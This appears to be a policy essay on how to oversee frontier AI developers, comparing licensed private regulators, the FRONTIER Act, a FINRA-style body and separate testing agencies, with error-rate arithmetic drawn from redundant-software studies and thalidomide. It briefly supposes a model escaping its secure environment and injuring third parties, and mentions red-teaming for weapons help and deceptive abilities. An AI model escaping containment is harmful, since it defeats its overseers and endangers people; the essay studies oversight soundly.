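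Within any one country this is alternative approval, because a yes from any licensed regulator is enough. The most lenient regulator would then set the standard, unless the government revoked its licence. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since they would all have to achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. The design therefore depends on the government being able to measure safety. If it can't, regulators can save money by providing less of it.

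The government could count crashes involving self-driving cars, but results are harder to measure for frontier AI. In Hadfield and Clark's own example, licensed companies red-team a model (attack it to find its weaknesses) to check whether it could help terrorists make biological weapons. Ideally there would be no terrorist attacks to count, so the licensing agency would appoint experts to judge whether each company's methods justified "high confidence" in a model. But these experts would need much the same knowledge as the red-teamers. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts, though perhaps not as many.

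Hadfield and Clark also warn that a market of regulators could fail if it had too few customers, for instance if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, which has roughly five labs. They suggest that a government might find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But supervising five regulators would be no easier than supervising five labs. A regulator with only two clients would also lose about half its income if one left, which would make it hard to be strict with either.

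Hadfield and Clark also worry about the private regulators' independence. The regulators might help their clients cheat, and governments might not pay for proper supervision. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had legal protection from liability for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the proposal mathematically, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy up the new regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that the proposal can't work unless governments are willing to discipline the private regulators. It is therefore a poor remedy when a government is simply reluctant to regulate AI.

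### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball builds on Hadfield and Clark but makes hiring a regulator voluntary. Developers who hire one would receive protection from lawsuits.

Under American tort law, people who suffer harm can sue whoever wrongfully caused it. If a fraudster uses an AI model to cheat thousands of people, the victims might try to sue the developer as well as the fraudster. Ball thinks this is a bad way to govern AI, because judges and juries without expertise would write the standards, one unusual case at a time. In his plan, a government commission would license private bodies that publish safety and security standards. A developer that chose to join one and passed a yearly audit would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.

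The immunity wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from its secure environment and injures third parties. Victims of break-ins like those of summer 2026 could therefore still sue.

Ball gives several reasons to license more than one body. Regulation tends to become more complicated and expensive over time, and a body that let this happen would lose clients. Different bodies could try different methods, including AI agents that monitor other AI systems. Some could specialise, for instance in models that anyone can download and modify, which need different safeguards from models that stay on a company's servers.

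He also makes a political argument against a single regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others. If one agency could stop AI products, they would all lobby it for rules protecting them from competition, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. The agency also could not count on an adequate budget. Ball points to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which Congress has underfunded even though its work often has support from both parties. This is a reasonable reply to the argument for concentrating scarce experts in one agency, since they achieve little if Congress underfunds it. But private bodies would have their own funding problem, because their money might come from the companies they were judging.

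Ball has designed a penalty to prevent a "race to the bottom". Suppose companies A and B both join regulator C because it is known to be lenient, and B's model then causes a major harm. The commission can revoke C's licence, and both companies then lose their immunity. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient regulator.

Ball calls this a blunt instrument, intended only for serious misconduct. Its bluntness may be a weakness as well as a deterrent. If C certified two of the five leading labs, revoking its licence would strip both of their legal protection at once, and the commission would face enormous pressure not to do it. A regulator that was only somewhat too lenient could probably keep its licence for years. Also, none of these bodies would be a gatekeeper, because a developer that failed every audit could still release its model and risk being sued without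 that protection.

ARI rejects the central bargain, saying that compliance with a federal regime alone should not give a developer immunity or a safe harbour under state law. It treats lawsuits as another check on developers that reviewers have wrongly passed. Ball would give up much of that check to persuade developers to accept a reviewer.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put a compulsory version of the idea before Congress. They introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July, according to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. King's account of the July text divides developers into tiers:

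- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to certify that they follow it.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would have to hire an IVO of their choice.

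The IVO would have a harder job than the auditors Illinois will require from 2028. Those audits only check whether a company keeps its own promises, while the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, if followed, was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. King compares the audit to a glance that confirms a student has answered the question, and the IVO's work to judging whether the argument is sound. The IVO would see the company's full operations and records. Every six months it would send its assessment to the developer and a new under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad report.

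An IVO could not block a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or deployment of one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also revoke the licence of an IVO that did biased or shoddy work. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, violations of an emergency order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million. The July bill also had rules on conflicts of interest, and required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor whether the market had enough verifiers.

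Supporters of the bill make nearly the same case as Hadfield and Clark. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill for setting one public standard and letting verifiers compete over how to test for it. King expects verifiers to work hard for their reputations, because no developer would want one that was slow, incompetent or expensive. But a verifier could also become faster and cheaper by looking less closely. The threat of losing its licence would deter this only if the Commerce Department read the reports carefully enough to notice. The agreement among these sources also counts for less because Ball held posts at both Fathom and King's think tank when he wrote his proposal.

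King sees a gap in the definition of a very large developer. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were. King would require an IVO once a developer crossed either the spending or the revenue threshold.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a regime for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The biggest reported change is that the bill would now leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. A developer could then face both a verifier it had chosen and a state reviewer it had not, which would make a lenient verifier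 less useful to developers.

Nobody knows whether enough competent verifiers would come forward. ARI says that no independent private market for this work exists yet and that one would take time to develop. It proposes that the government do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved private bodies if a healthy market appears, while keeping the power to step in. The supply of verifiers may be tested sooner than ARI expected. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. With so little time, most developers will presumably hire people they already know.

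### A private regulator without competitors

Another plan would also use a private reviewer, but only one. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece from later that month, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury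 Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

Once compulsory, this body would be a single gatekeeper. Developers couldn't shop for a lenient reviewer, but they would jointly pay the only one. FINRA deals with this conflict of interest by giving public members a majority on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports a concern that this protection can weaken over time, as public members acquire conflicts of their own. It also says allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo probably wouldn't trust an industry-funded American body.

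Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also favours a single private overseer, but for a different reason. Insurers pay for their clients' accidents, so they have an incentive to make clients more careful. But critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win market share. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual that they would own together. So even supporters of private oversight disagree about whether competition improves it.

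The private plans differ in their details:

| Plan | Who licenses or supervises | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | What happens to a lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government | Developer | Developer, which must pick one | Government restricts or revokes its licence |
| Ball | Government commission | Private funders, including developers | Developer, which may also stay out | It loses its licence, and all its clients lose their immunity |
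| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department | Developer | Developer, which must pick one if very large | Commerce revokes its licence |
| FINRA-style body | Probably a federal agency, as the SEC does for FINRA | Industry as a whole | Nobody, since there is only one | The supervisor must reform it, with no rival to replace it |

### Keeping the tester apart from the regulator

A regulator that does its own testing and is under pressure to approve a model might not look hard for faults, or might understate those it finds. A separate tester has less reason to do either because it takes no part in the decision. Separation also makes it easier to assign blame. If an approved model does serious harm and the test report is on record, outsiders can see whether the testers missed the danger or the regulator ignored their warning.

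In Britain, access to developers is a further reason for having more than one reviewer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) discusses whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) should become the country's regulator for frontier AI. AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and some people argue that it would find it harder to work with them on the science of safety if it could also punish them. The argument would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the best option might be to keep AISI as a separate source of expertise, much like the National Cyber Security Centre, and have it inform an independent regulator.

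King takes the same view of the American testing centre, CAISI, which could develop methods that everyone trusts while other officials handled licensing and enforcement. The SAFE AI Act would instead let CAISI restrict developers as well as evaluate their models. The Council on Foreign Relations article would divide the work further, separating the definition of "safe" and "tested" from the shared testing tools and from the evaluations. Under its proposal, industry could fund the tools, but only neutral sources should fund the definitions.

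Separating the tester from the regulator creates a risk that the regulator will ignore the tester. The history of nuclear safety gives some idea of how serious this risk is.

### The American reactor committee

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and its staff check each application. A second group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then reviews the application and the staff's work. By law it has at most 15 members, who serve four-year terms. Most are outside engineers and scientists who work part time. The committee discusses most cases in public and gives the commissioners written advice, but it cannot refuse a licence because the commissioners make the decision.

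The committee owes its legal position to a dispute in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was considering an experimental reactor called Fermi 1, south of Detroit. The committee, at the time an internal advisory group, reported that there was too little evidence that the reactor could run safely at that site. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law. The law required it to review every application for a power reactor and to make its reports public unless they contained classified information.

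In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1, and some of the fuel melted. This only partly vindicates the committee, because the plate was itself a late safety addition and the accident caused no serious release of radiation. The change in the law is more instructive, because after 1957 the commission could still overrule the committee, but not in secret. The committee can't block anything, so most of its influence comes from this openness.

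The committee is not fully independent, though. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints its members, and they mostly review other people's calculations instead of doing their own. In May 2025 the President issued an executive order requiring the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus its reviews on new or noteworthy issues. Without the 1957 law, he could have gone further. AISI, a testing institute that exists only by ministerial decision, has no such protection.

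### France merges its experts with its regulator

France had a more ambitious separation between expert assessment and decision-making, but gave it up. From 2002 an expert institute, the IRSN, assessed the safety of reactors. The nuclear safety authority, the ASN, made the decisions. The IRSN had roughly 1,700 staff by the end, and the ASN had about 500. Unlike a committee of advisers, the IRSN did its own research and could run experiments. From 2015 the law also required it to publish its opinions, so the public could compare the experts' advice with the regulator's decision.

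In February 2023 the government announced that it would merge the two. It was planning at least six large new reactors and wanted quicker decisions. IRSN staff went on strike, and the National Assembly rejected the merger that March. The government then introduced a separate bill, which became law in May 2024. The merged body, the ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025 with about 2,000 staff.

Supporters of the merger said it would end the passing of files between two organisations, put scarce specialists in one place, and let the authority give one consistent message in an emergency. They could point to other countries that keep their experts inside the regulator, including Japan, which merged its expert body into its regulator in 2014. The arguments from expertise and accountability for a single AI gatekeeper are largely the same.

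Opponents replied that the old system worked, and that nobody had identified a failure the merger would fix. They feared that experts would soften their conclusions once they shared bosses with the decision-makers, and that the public would lose an independent second opinion. They also expected the reorganisation to distract the experts just as the new reactors increased their workload.

Parliament tried to address the main concern by requiring the ASNR to distinguish in its internal rules between staff who assess a case and staff who prepare the decision. This is weaker than having two institutions, since the same leadership runs both groups and applies the rules. The ASNR has operated for less than two years, too short a time to show whether the merger has made reactors more or less safe, because serious accidents are rare under either system. An earlier sign would be whether the ASNR still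 publishes expert opinions that its decision-makers then reject. If it no longer did, the opponents' fear would look justified.

France had more than 2,000 staff to divide, and its government still concluded that the division took up too much time. The safety team of the EU's AI Office is far smaller, and splitting it into testers and deciders could leave too few of either. Britain and the United States already have testing institutes but have not yet created a permanent gatekeeper, so they could keep the two apart from the start, which is much easier than separating them later.

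To avoid the outcome of 1956, the deciding body would need a duty to publish its reasons whenever it went against the testers. Some findings about frontier models would be too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model. The testers could publish their conclusion and show the method only to a few legislators with security clearance.

### The three designs compared

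| | Joint approval | Competing licensed reviewers | Separate examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Every reviewer | Usually only the government, in an emergency | Only the deciding body |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The law | The developer | The law |
| Who pays | Mostly taxpayers | Mostly the developer | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |
| What must be true for it to work | Reviewers catch different faults, and seldom block safe models | The government can recognise a lax reviewer and is willing to revoke its licence | Testers have full access and can publish, and the deciding body has to answer them |

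## How much a second reviewer catches

Joint approval produces fewer misses and more false blocks than a single reviewer. A government would want to know the size of both effects before paying for a second or third reviewer. Both depend partly on how often each reviewer makes mistakes, but more on how often two reviewers make the same mistake about the same model.

Let m be the chance that a reviewer approves a dangerous model (a miss), and f the chance that it refuses a model that is safe enough (a false block). The examples below use m = 0.2 and f = 0.1. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for frontier AI.

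### If errors are independent

Suppose n reviewers have the same m and f, and their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake about a model makes another's no more likely. Under joint approval, a dangerous model gets through only if every reviewer misses it. The first misses a share m of dangerous models, the second misses a share m of those, and so on, so the share that gets past all n reviewers is m^n. A safe model gets through only if no reviewer refuses it. The chance of that is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of a false block is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

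Alternative approval reverses the pattern. It stops a dangerous model only if every reviewer catches it, so the chance of a miss is 1 − (1 − m)^n. It blocks a safe model only if every reviewer wrongly refuses it, so the chance of a false block is f^n.

| Rule | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false block |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 0.04 | 0.19 |
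| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 0.104 | 0.028 |

With three reviewers, joint approval lets through fewer than one dangerous model in 100 but blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. Alternative approval almost never blocks a safe model but lets through nearly half of the dangerous ones. If two of the three must approve, both errors are less common than with a single reviewer.

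Each further reviewer under joint approval also catches far fewer dangerous models than the one before, but wrongly blocks almost as many safe ones. Out of 100 dangerous models, the second reviewer catches 16 that the first missed, and the third catches about three more. Out of 100 safe models, the second wrongly blocks nine more and the third another eight.

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared hierarchies, in which a project must pass every level (joint approval), with polyarchies, in which any one unit can accept it (alternative approval). In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) used the same two errors to extend Landau's theory of redundancy, and asked how far NASA's organisation explained the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. For NASA, a miss meant launching an unsafe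 shuttle, and a false block meant grounding a safe one.

The order of review also affects the workload. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that in a hierarchy the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The first reviewer approves 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so the second has 865 to examine. Under alternative approval, the second reviewer sees only the 135 models that the first refused. About 30 percent of these (40 models) are dangerous, compared with 5 percent of those the first reviewer saw. A reviewer of last resort would need to be stricter than the others, although developers would hope to find a more lenient one.

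### If some errors have a common cause

Now suppose that a share b of each reviewer's misses comes from a cause that affects all of them, such as a gap in a test that they all use. The rest of their misses are still independent. The chance that all n reviewers miss a dangerous model is then roughly

bm + ((1 − b)m)^n.

The first part doesn't contain n, so adding reviewers can't reduce it. With m = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the chance of a miss is 0.2 with one reviewer, 0.11 with two and 0.101 with three, and it never falls below 0.1. If the errors were independent, the chances would be 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008.

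In this example, making the two reviewers less alike would be better than hiring a third. If the shared part of their misses fell from a half to a quarter, the chance that both miss a dangerous model would be about 0.07. Adding more reviewers could not reduce the chance of a miss that far if the shared part stayed at a half.

### Why separate reviewers miss the same models

Reviewers can share errors without copying each other, hiring the same people or using the same tests. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and a computer accepts the majority's answer. They proved that programs written by teams with no contact will still tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

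The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose half of all dangerous models can help with cyberattacks and the other half with biological weapons. Reviewer A is good at finding the cyberattack risk and poor at finding the biological one. A second reviewer could use the same method as A, or a different method with the opposite strengths.

| | Reviewer A | Second reviewer, same method | Second reviewer, different method |
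|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the cyber danger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Chance of missing the biological danger | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Average chance of a miss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that A also misses the same model | – | 0.0625 | 0.0175 |

With the same method, both reviewers miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the cyber models and 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 of the biological ones, an average of 0.0625. If their misses were independent across all the models, the figure would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It is higher, even though the reviewers never talked to each other, because a model that A misses is probably a biological one, which the second reviewer will probably find hard too.

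In Eckhardt and Lee's general result, the chance of a joint miss equals m² plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much the chance of a miss varies from one hazard to another. Here the variance is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the chance of a joint miss is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. Because the variance can't be negative, reviewers who use the same method can never do better than they would if their misses were independent. They can only do as well if every hazard is equally hard to find, which is very unlikely.

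In an example that Eckhardt and Lee thought realistic for software, five programs voting by majority failed about 100 times less often than one program. A calculation that assumed the programs failed independently predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would have taken 17 programs instead of five.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods. In the formula for the chance of a joint miss, the variance is then replaced by the covariance between the two methods' chances of missing each hazard. This covariance is negative if the hazards that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the table it is −0.0225, so the chance of a joint miss is 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175. Two reviewers with different methods can therefore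 have a lower chance of a joint miss than if their misses were independent, even though neither reviewer is individually better than before.

This also means that improving each reviewer can make the pair worse. Suppose both reviewers adopt the better of their two tests for each hazard. Each then misses 5 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent. But if the same test always gives both reviewers the same result, they both miss the same 5 percent, nearly three times as many as they both missed when each used its own method. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs more alike.

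A single agency that ran both tests and refused any model that failed either would also miss 1.75 percent of dangerous models, so this arithmetic doesn't show that two institutions are needed. Supporters of several reviewers also need to argue that one agency wouldn't maintain two good methods or wouldn't act on both. Their opponents need to explain how a single agency would avoid settling on one method.

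### Two ways to check railway software

Some experimental evidence that different methods help comes from people checking software for faults. Checking software is closer to a safety review than writing it is, because everybody examines the same product. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data on 63 computer science students who looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program. Of the students, 27 read the code and the other 36 tested how the program behaved.

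The average code reader missed 42.6 percent of the faults and the average tester 48.3 percent. From the results for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults a pair would miss:

| Pair | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One of each | 18.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 20.6% |

A code reader would have done better to work with a tester than with another code reader, even though testers were worse on average, because testers were good at finding some of the faults that code readers usually missed. For example, 81 percent of code readers missed one fault, compared with 28 percent of testers. Another fault was missed by 94 percent of testers but only 15 percent of code readers. This suggests that if a government's two best agencies work in the same way, the best second reviewer may be a weaker agency that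 works differently.

The mixed pair did better than independence predicts in only one of the two programs. In the other it missed 19.9 percent of the faults, slightly more than the predicted 19.4 percent but fewer than either pair of the same kind. The experiment covered only 16 faults and counted them equally. Littlewood and colleagues stress that finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a program much safer, because some faults cause far more failures than others. An AI reviewer that finds ten minor faults may likewise be less useful than a reviewer that finds one serious fault.

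### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separate teams make independent errors. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

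Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates observed for each, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for either mistake. The shared faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities, so contact between students probably doesn't explain them.

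The data behind this result also show a large benefit from redundant software, although people have often cited the result as a reason not to use it, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while three programs voting by majority failed on about 40. Joint approval is closer to the case of two programs, where a failure is missed only if both fail. The published counts show that an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, so a second program would have caught about 98 percent of the first one's failures. If the programs had failed independently, the pair would have done much better still, failing together on fewer than one input in a million.

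These are averages, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A government that appoints three reviewers gets one particular group, which may be better or worse than average.

Knight and Leveson also found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs, but for an average pair, the shared part of the failures was only about 2 percent. A fault that two programs share doesn't affect the other 25, and even those two may fail on different inputs. The value of 0.5 for b in the examples here is therefore an assumption rather than their finding, and the right value for AI reviewers could be much lower or higher.

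### The criticism

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and some of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used students and a casual programming process, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use.

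In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that their own programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that their critics had ever tested for independence. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, led by David Eckhardt and reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used methods close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the failures again weren't independent, although groups of three programs failed about 30 times less often than single ones.

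Part of the dispute concerns what counts as a shared error. The UCLA team reported that among 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and that many of theirs had. The same could easily happen with AI reviewers. One might miss a dangerous ability because its testers ran out of time, and another because it never thought to look. Their reports would have different weaknesses, but both reviewers would still approve the model.

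Knight and Leveson said that their result applied to one small problem and might not extend to others. They didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless, and only advised against relying on it for very high reliability. The same caution seems right for AI review. We can't infer from the experiment how often two AI reviewers would fail together, but it is a good reason not to multiply their error rates without evidence that they fail independently.

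Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes harder to catch. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the separation would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers. Such communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Two AI reviewers who never spoke to each other would be less likely to copy each other's mistakes, but neither could warn the other about a new danger.

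### When a third reviewer is worth having

Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, that missing a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm, and that blocking a safe one does 20. If a reviewer lowers the chance of missing a dangerous model, the expected harm per submitted model falls by that reduction times 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. If the reviewer raises the chance of blocking a safe model, the expected harm rises by that increase times 0.95 × 20 = 19.

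When every reviewer must approve, adding a second independent reviewer reduces the chance of a miss from 0.2 to 0.04, a benefit of 8. It also raises the chance of a false block from 0.1 to 0.19, a loss of 1.71. If half of the misses are shared, the benefit falls to 4.5, which is still well above the loss, so the second reviewer is worth having in both cases.

A third independent reviewer reduces the chance of a miss by only 0.032, a benefit of 1.6, while its additional false blocks do 1.54 in harm. The salaries of the reviewer's staff would probably outweigh the difference. If half of the misses are shared but false blocks are still independent, the benefit is only 0.45, so the third reviewer does more harm than good. If half of the false blocks were shared too, the harm would fall to about 0.85, which is still more than the benefit.

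The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The next table varies one input at a time and shows whether each reviewer's benefit outweighs the harm from the false blocks that reviewer adds.

| Change to the example | Second, independent | Second, half shared | Third, independent | Third, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| A miss costs 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
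| A false block costs 100 | No | No | No | No |
| One model in 100 is dangerous | No | No | No | No |
| Each reviewer misses half of dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each reviewer blocks 2% of safe models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who accept the same arithmetic may therefore disagree about the number of reviewers because they disagree about how dangerous the models are. Someone who thinks a miss could kill millions of people will want a third reviewer even if half of its misses are shared. But someone who thinks only one model in 100 is dangerous, and that a miss would do no more harm than in the example, will not even want a second.

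Judging by the table, governments should also consider how often a reviewer blocks safe models when they choose reviewers. A third reviewer that rarely does so is worth having even if it shares half of its misses with the others. An additional reviewer also has more left to catch when the others are worse at finding dangers.

### Voting instead of a veto for everyone

So far each new reviewer has received a veto, but this may not be the best use of it. Sah and Stiglitz show in their 1988 article that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals also grows, but by less than the number of members. The reason can be seen by adding up the expected cost of misses and false blocks for each model under the original assumptions:

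| Rule | Cost if misses are independent | Cost if half of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Four reviewers, three must approve | 2.4 | 6.2 |

A vote among three reviewers works about as well as giving each a veto if their misses are independent, and clearly better if half their misses are shared. Shared misses get through under either rule, so the third veto prevents few additional misses but still causes false blocks. If misses were independent, a fourth reviewer would help a lot, but only if one reviewer could be outvoted.

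Eckhardt and Lee's analysis implies a serious weakness in voting, though. If most reviewers would miss a hazard, they will usually outvote one who catches it. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 0.6 chance of missing a new kind of danger. A vote among three would have a 0.648 chance of missing it, slightly worse than a single reviewer, whereas joint approval would have only a 0.216 chance. Voting therefore suits familiar dangers better than new ones, and the new ones may be the main reason to review frontier models.

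Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member of a committee reports only a yes or a no. An AI reviewer can often also show evidence, such as how it got weapons advice out of a model. This gives separate examination an advantage over a vote. Suppose three independent examiners report to a deciding body, which checks any danger they claim to have found. It confirms 95 percent of the real dangers and dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms. The chance of a miss is then about 0.058 and the chance of a false block about 0.027, for a total cost of 3.4, which is lower than under any of the three-reviewer rules in the table.

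But the result depends on the deciding body. If it dismissed half of the real dangers, because it was careless or somebody in power wanted the model released, the cost would rise to nearly 26, more than twice that of a single reviewer that acted on its own findings.

The calculations in this section also hold m and f fixed. A reviewer can usually reduce its misses by becoming stricter, though this also causes more false blocks, so a government that wants fewer misses could tighten one reviewer's standard instead of hiring another. And if reviewers relax because others are checking too, m rises with each new reviewer. With two independent reviewers under joint approval, the second adds no benefit if each one's chance of a miss rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2.

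## Whether separate agencies catch different faults: drugs and aircraft

Drug and aircraft regulators in different countries have judged the same products for decades. We can see from their decisions how often a second agency found a fault the first had missed, and what it had to do to find it, though we can't use them to estimate an error rate for AI reviewers.

### Thalidomide

The best-known example in favor of a second agency is thalidomide, a German sedative. When the American firm Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 for permission to sell it, Canada and more than 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Thackray Health Heroes' *Frances Oldham Kelsey (1914-2015)*. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. In an FDA oral history, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors expected a sleeping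 pill to be an easy case.

Kelsey was not looking for birth defects when she began reviewing the studies in people. A chemist and a second pharmacologist reviewed the rest, and all three found problems. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Animals had tolerated large doses, but they absorbed the drug poorly, so their tolerance was weak evidence that it was safe. Warsh (2018) points out that the popular story of a lone heroine leaves out the other two reviewers.

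In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety and asked what the drug did in pregnancy, since a fetus might be exposed to it for months. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy, and offered to put a warning on the label. The company still hadn't satisfied the FDA in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because of evidence that it caused severe deformities in babies.

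Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA traced 17 of them in the United States. About half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and most of the others had received it because Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for trials. Such trials needed no permission at the time. New rules in 1962 and 1963 required companies to send the FDA safety evidence before they tested a drug on people. An AI gatekeeper that controlled only public release would leave a similar gap, because developers could give selected customers early access without its permission.

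The thalidomide case is weaker evidence for a second reviewer than it appears. Britain had no official body to vet new drugs until 1963, so its "approval" of thalidomide involved little or no independent review. The FDA may have been one of the first agencies to examine the drug seriously, rather than the twenty-second. Kelsey also said that the FDA's objections were largely "on theoretical grounds". The agency had no test that revealed the danger, but it refused to approve the drug without evidence that it was safe.

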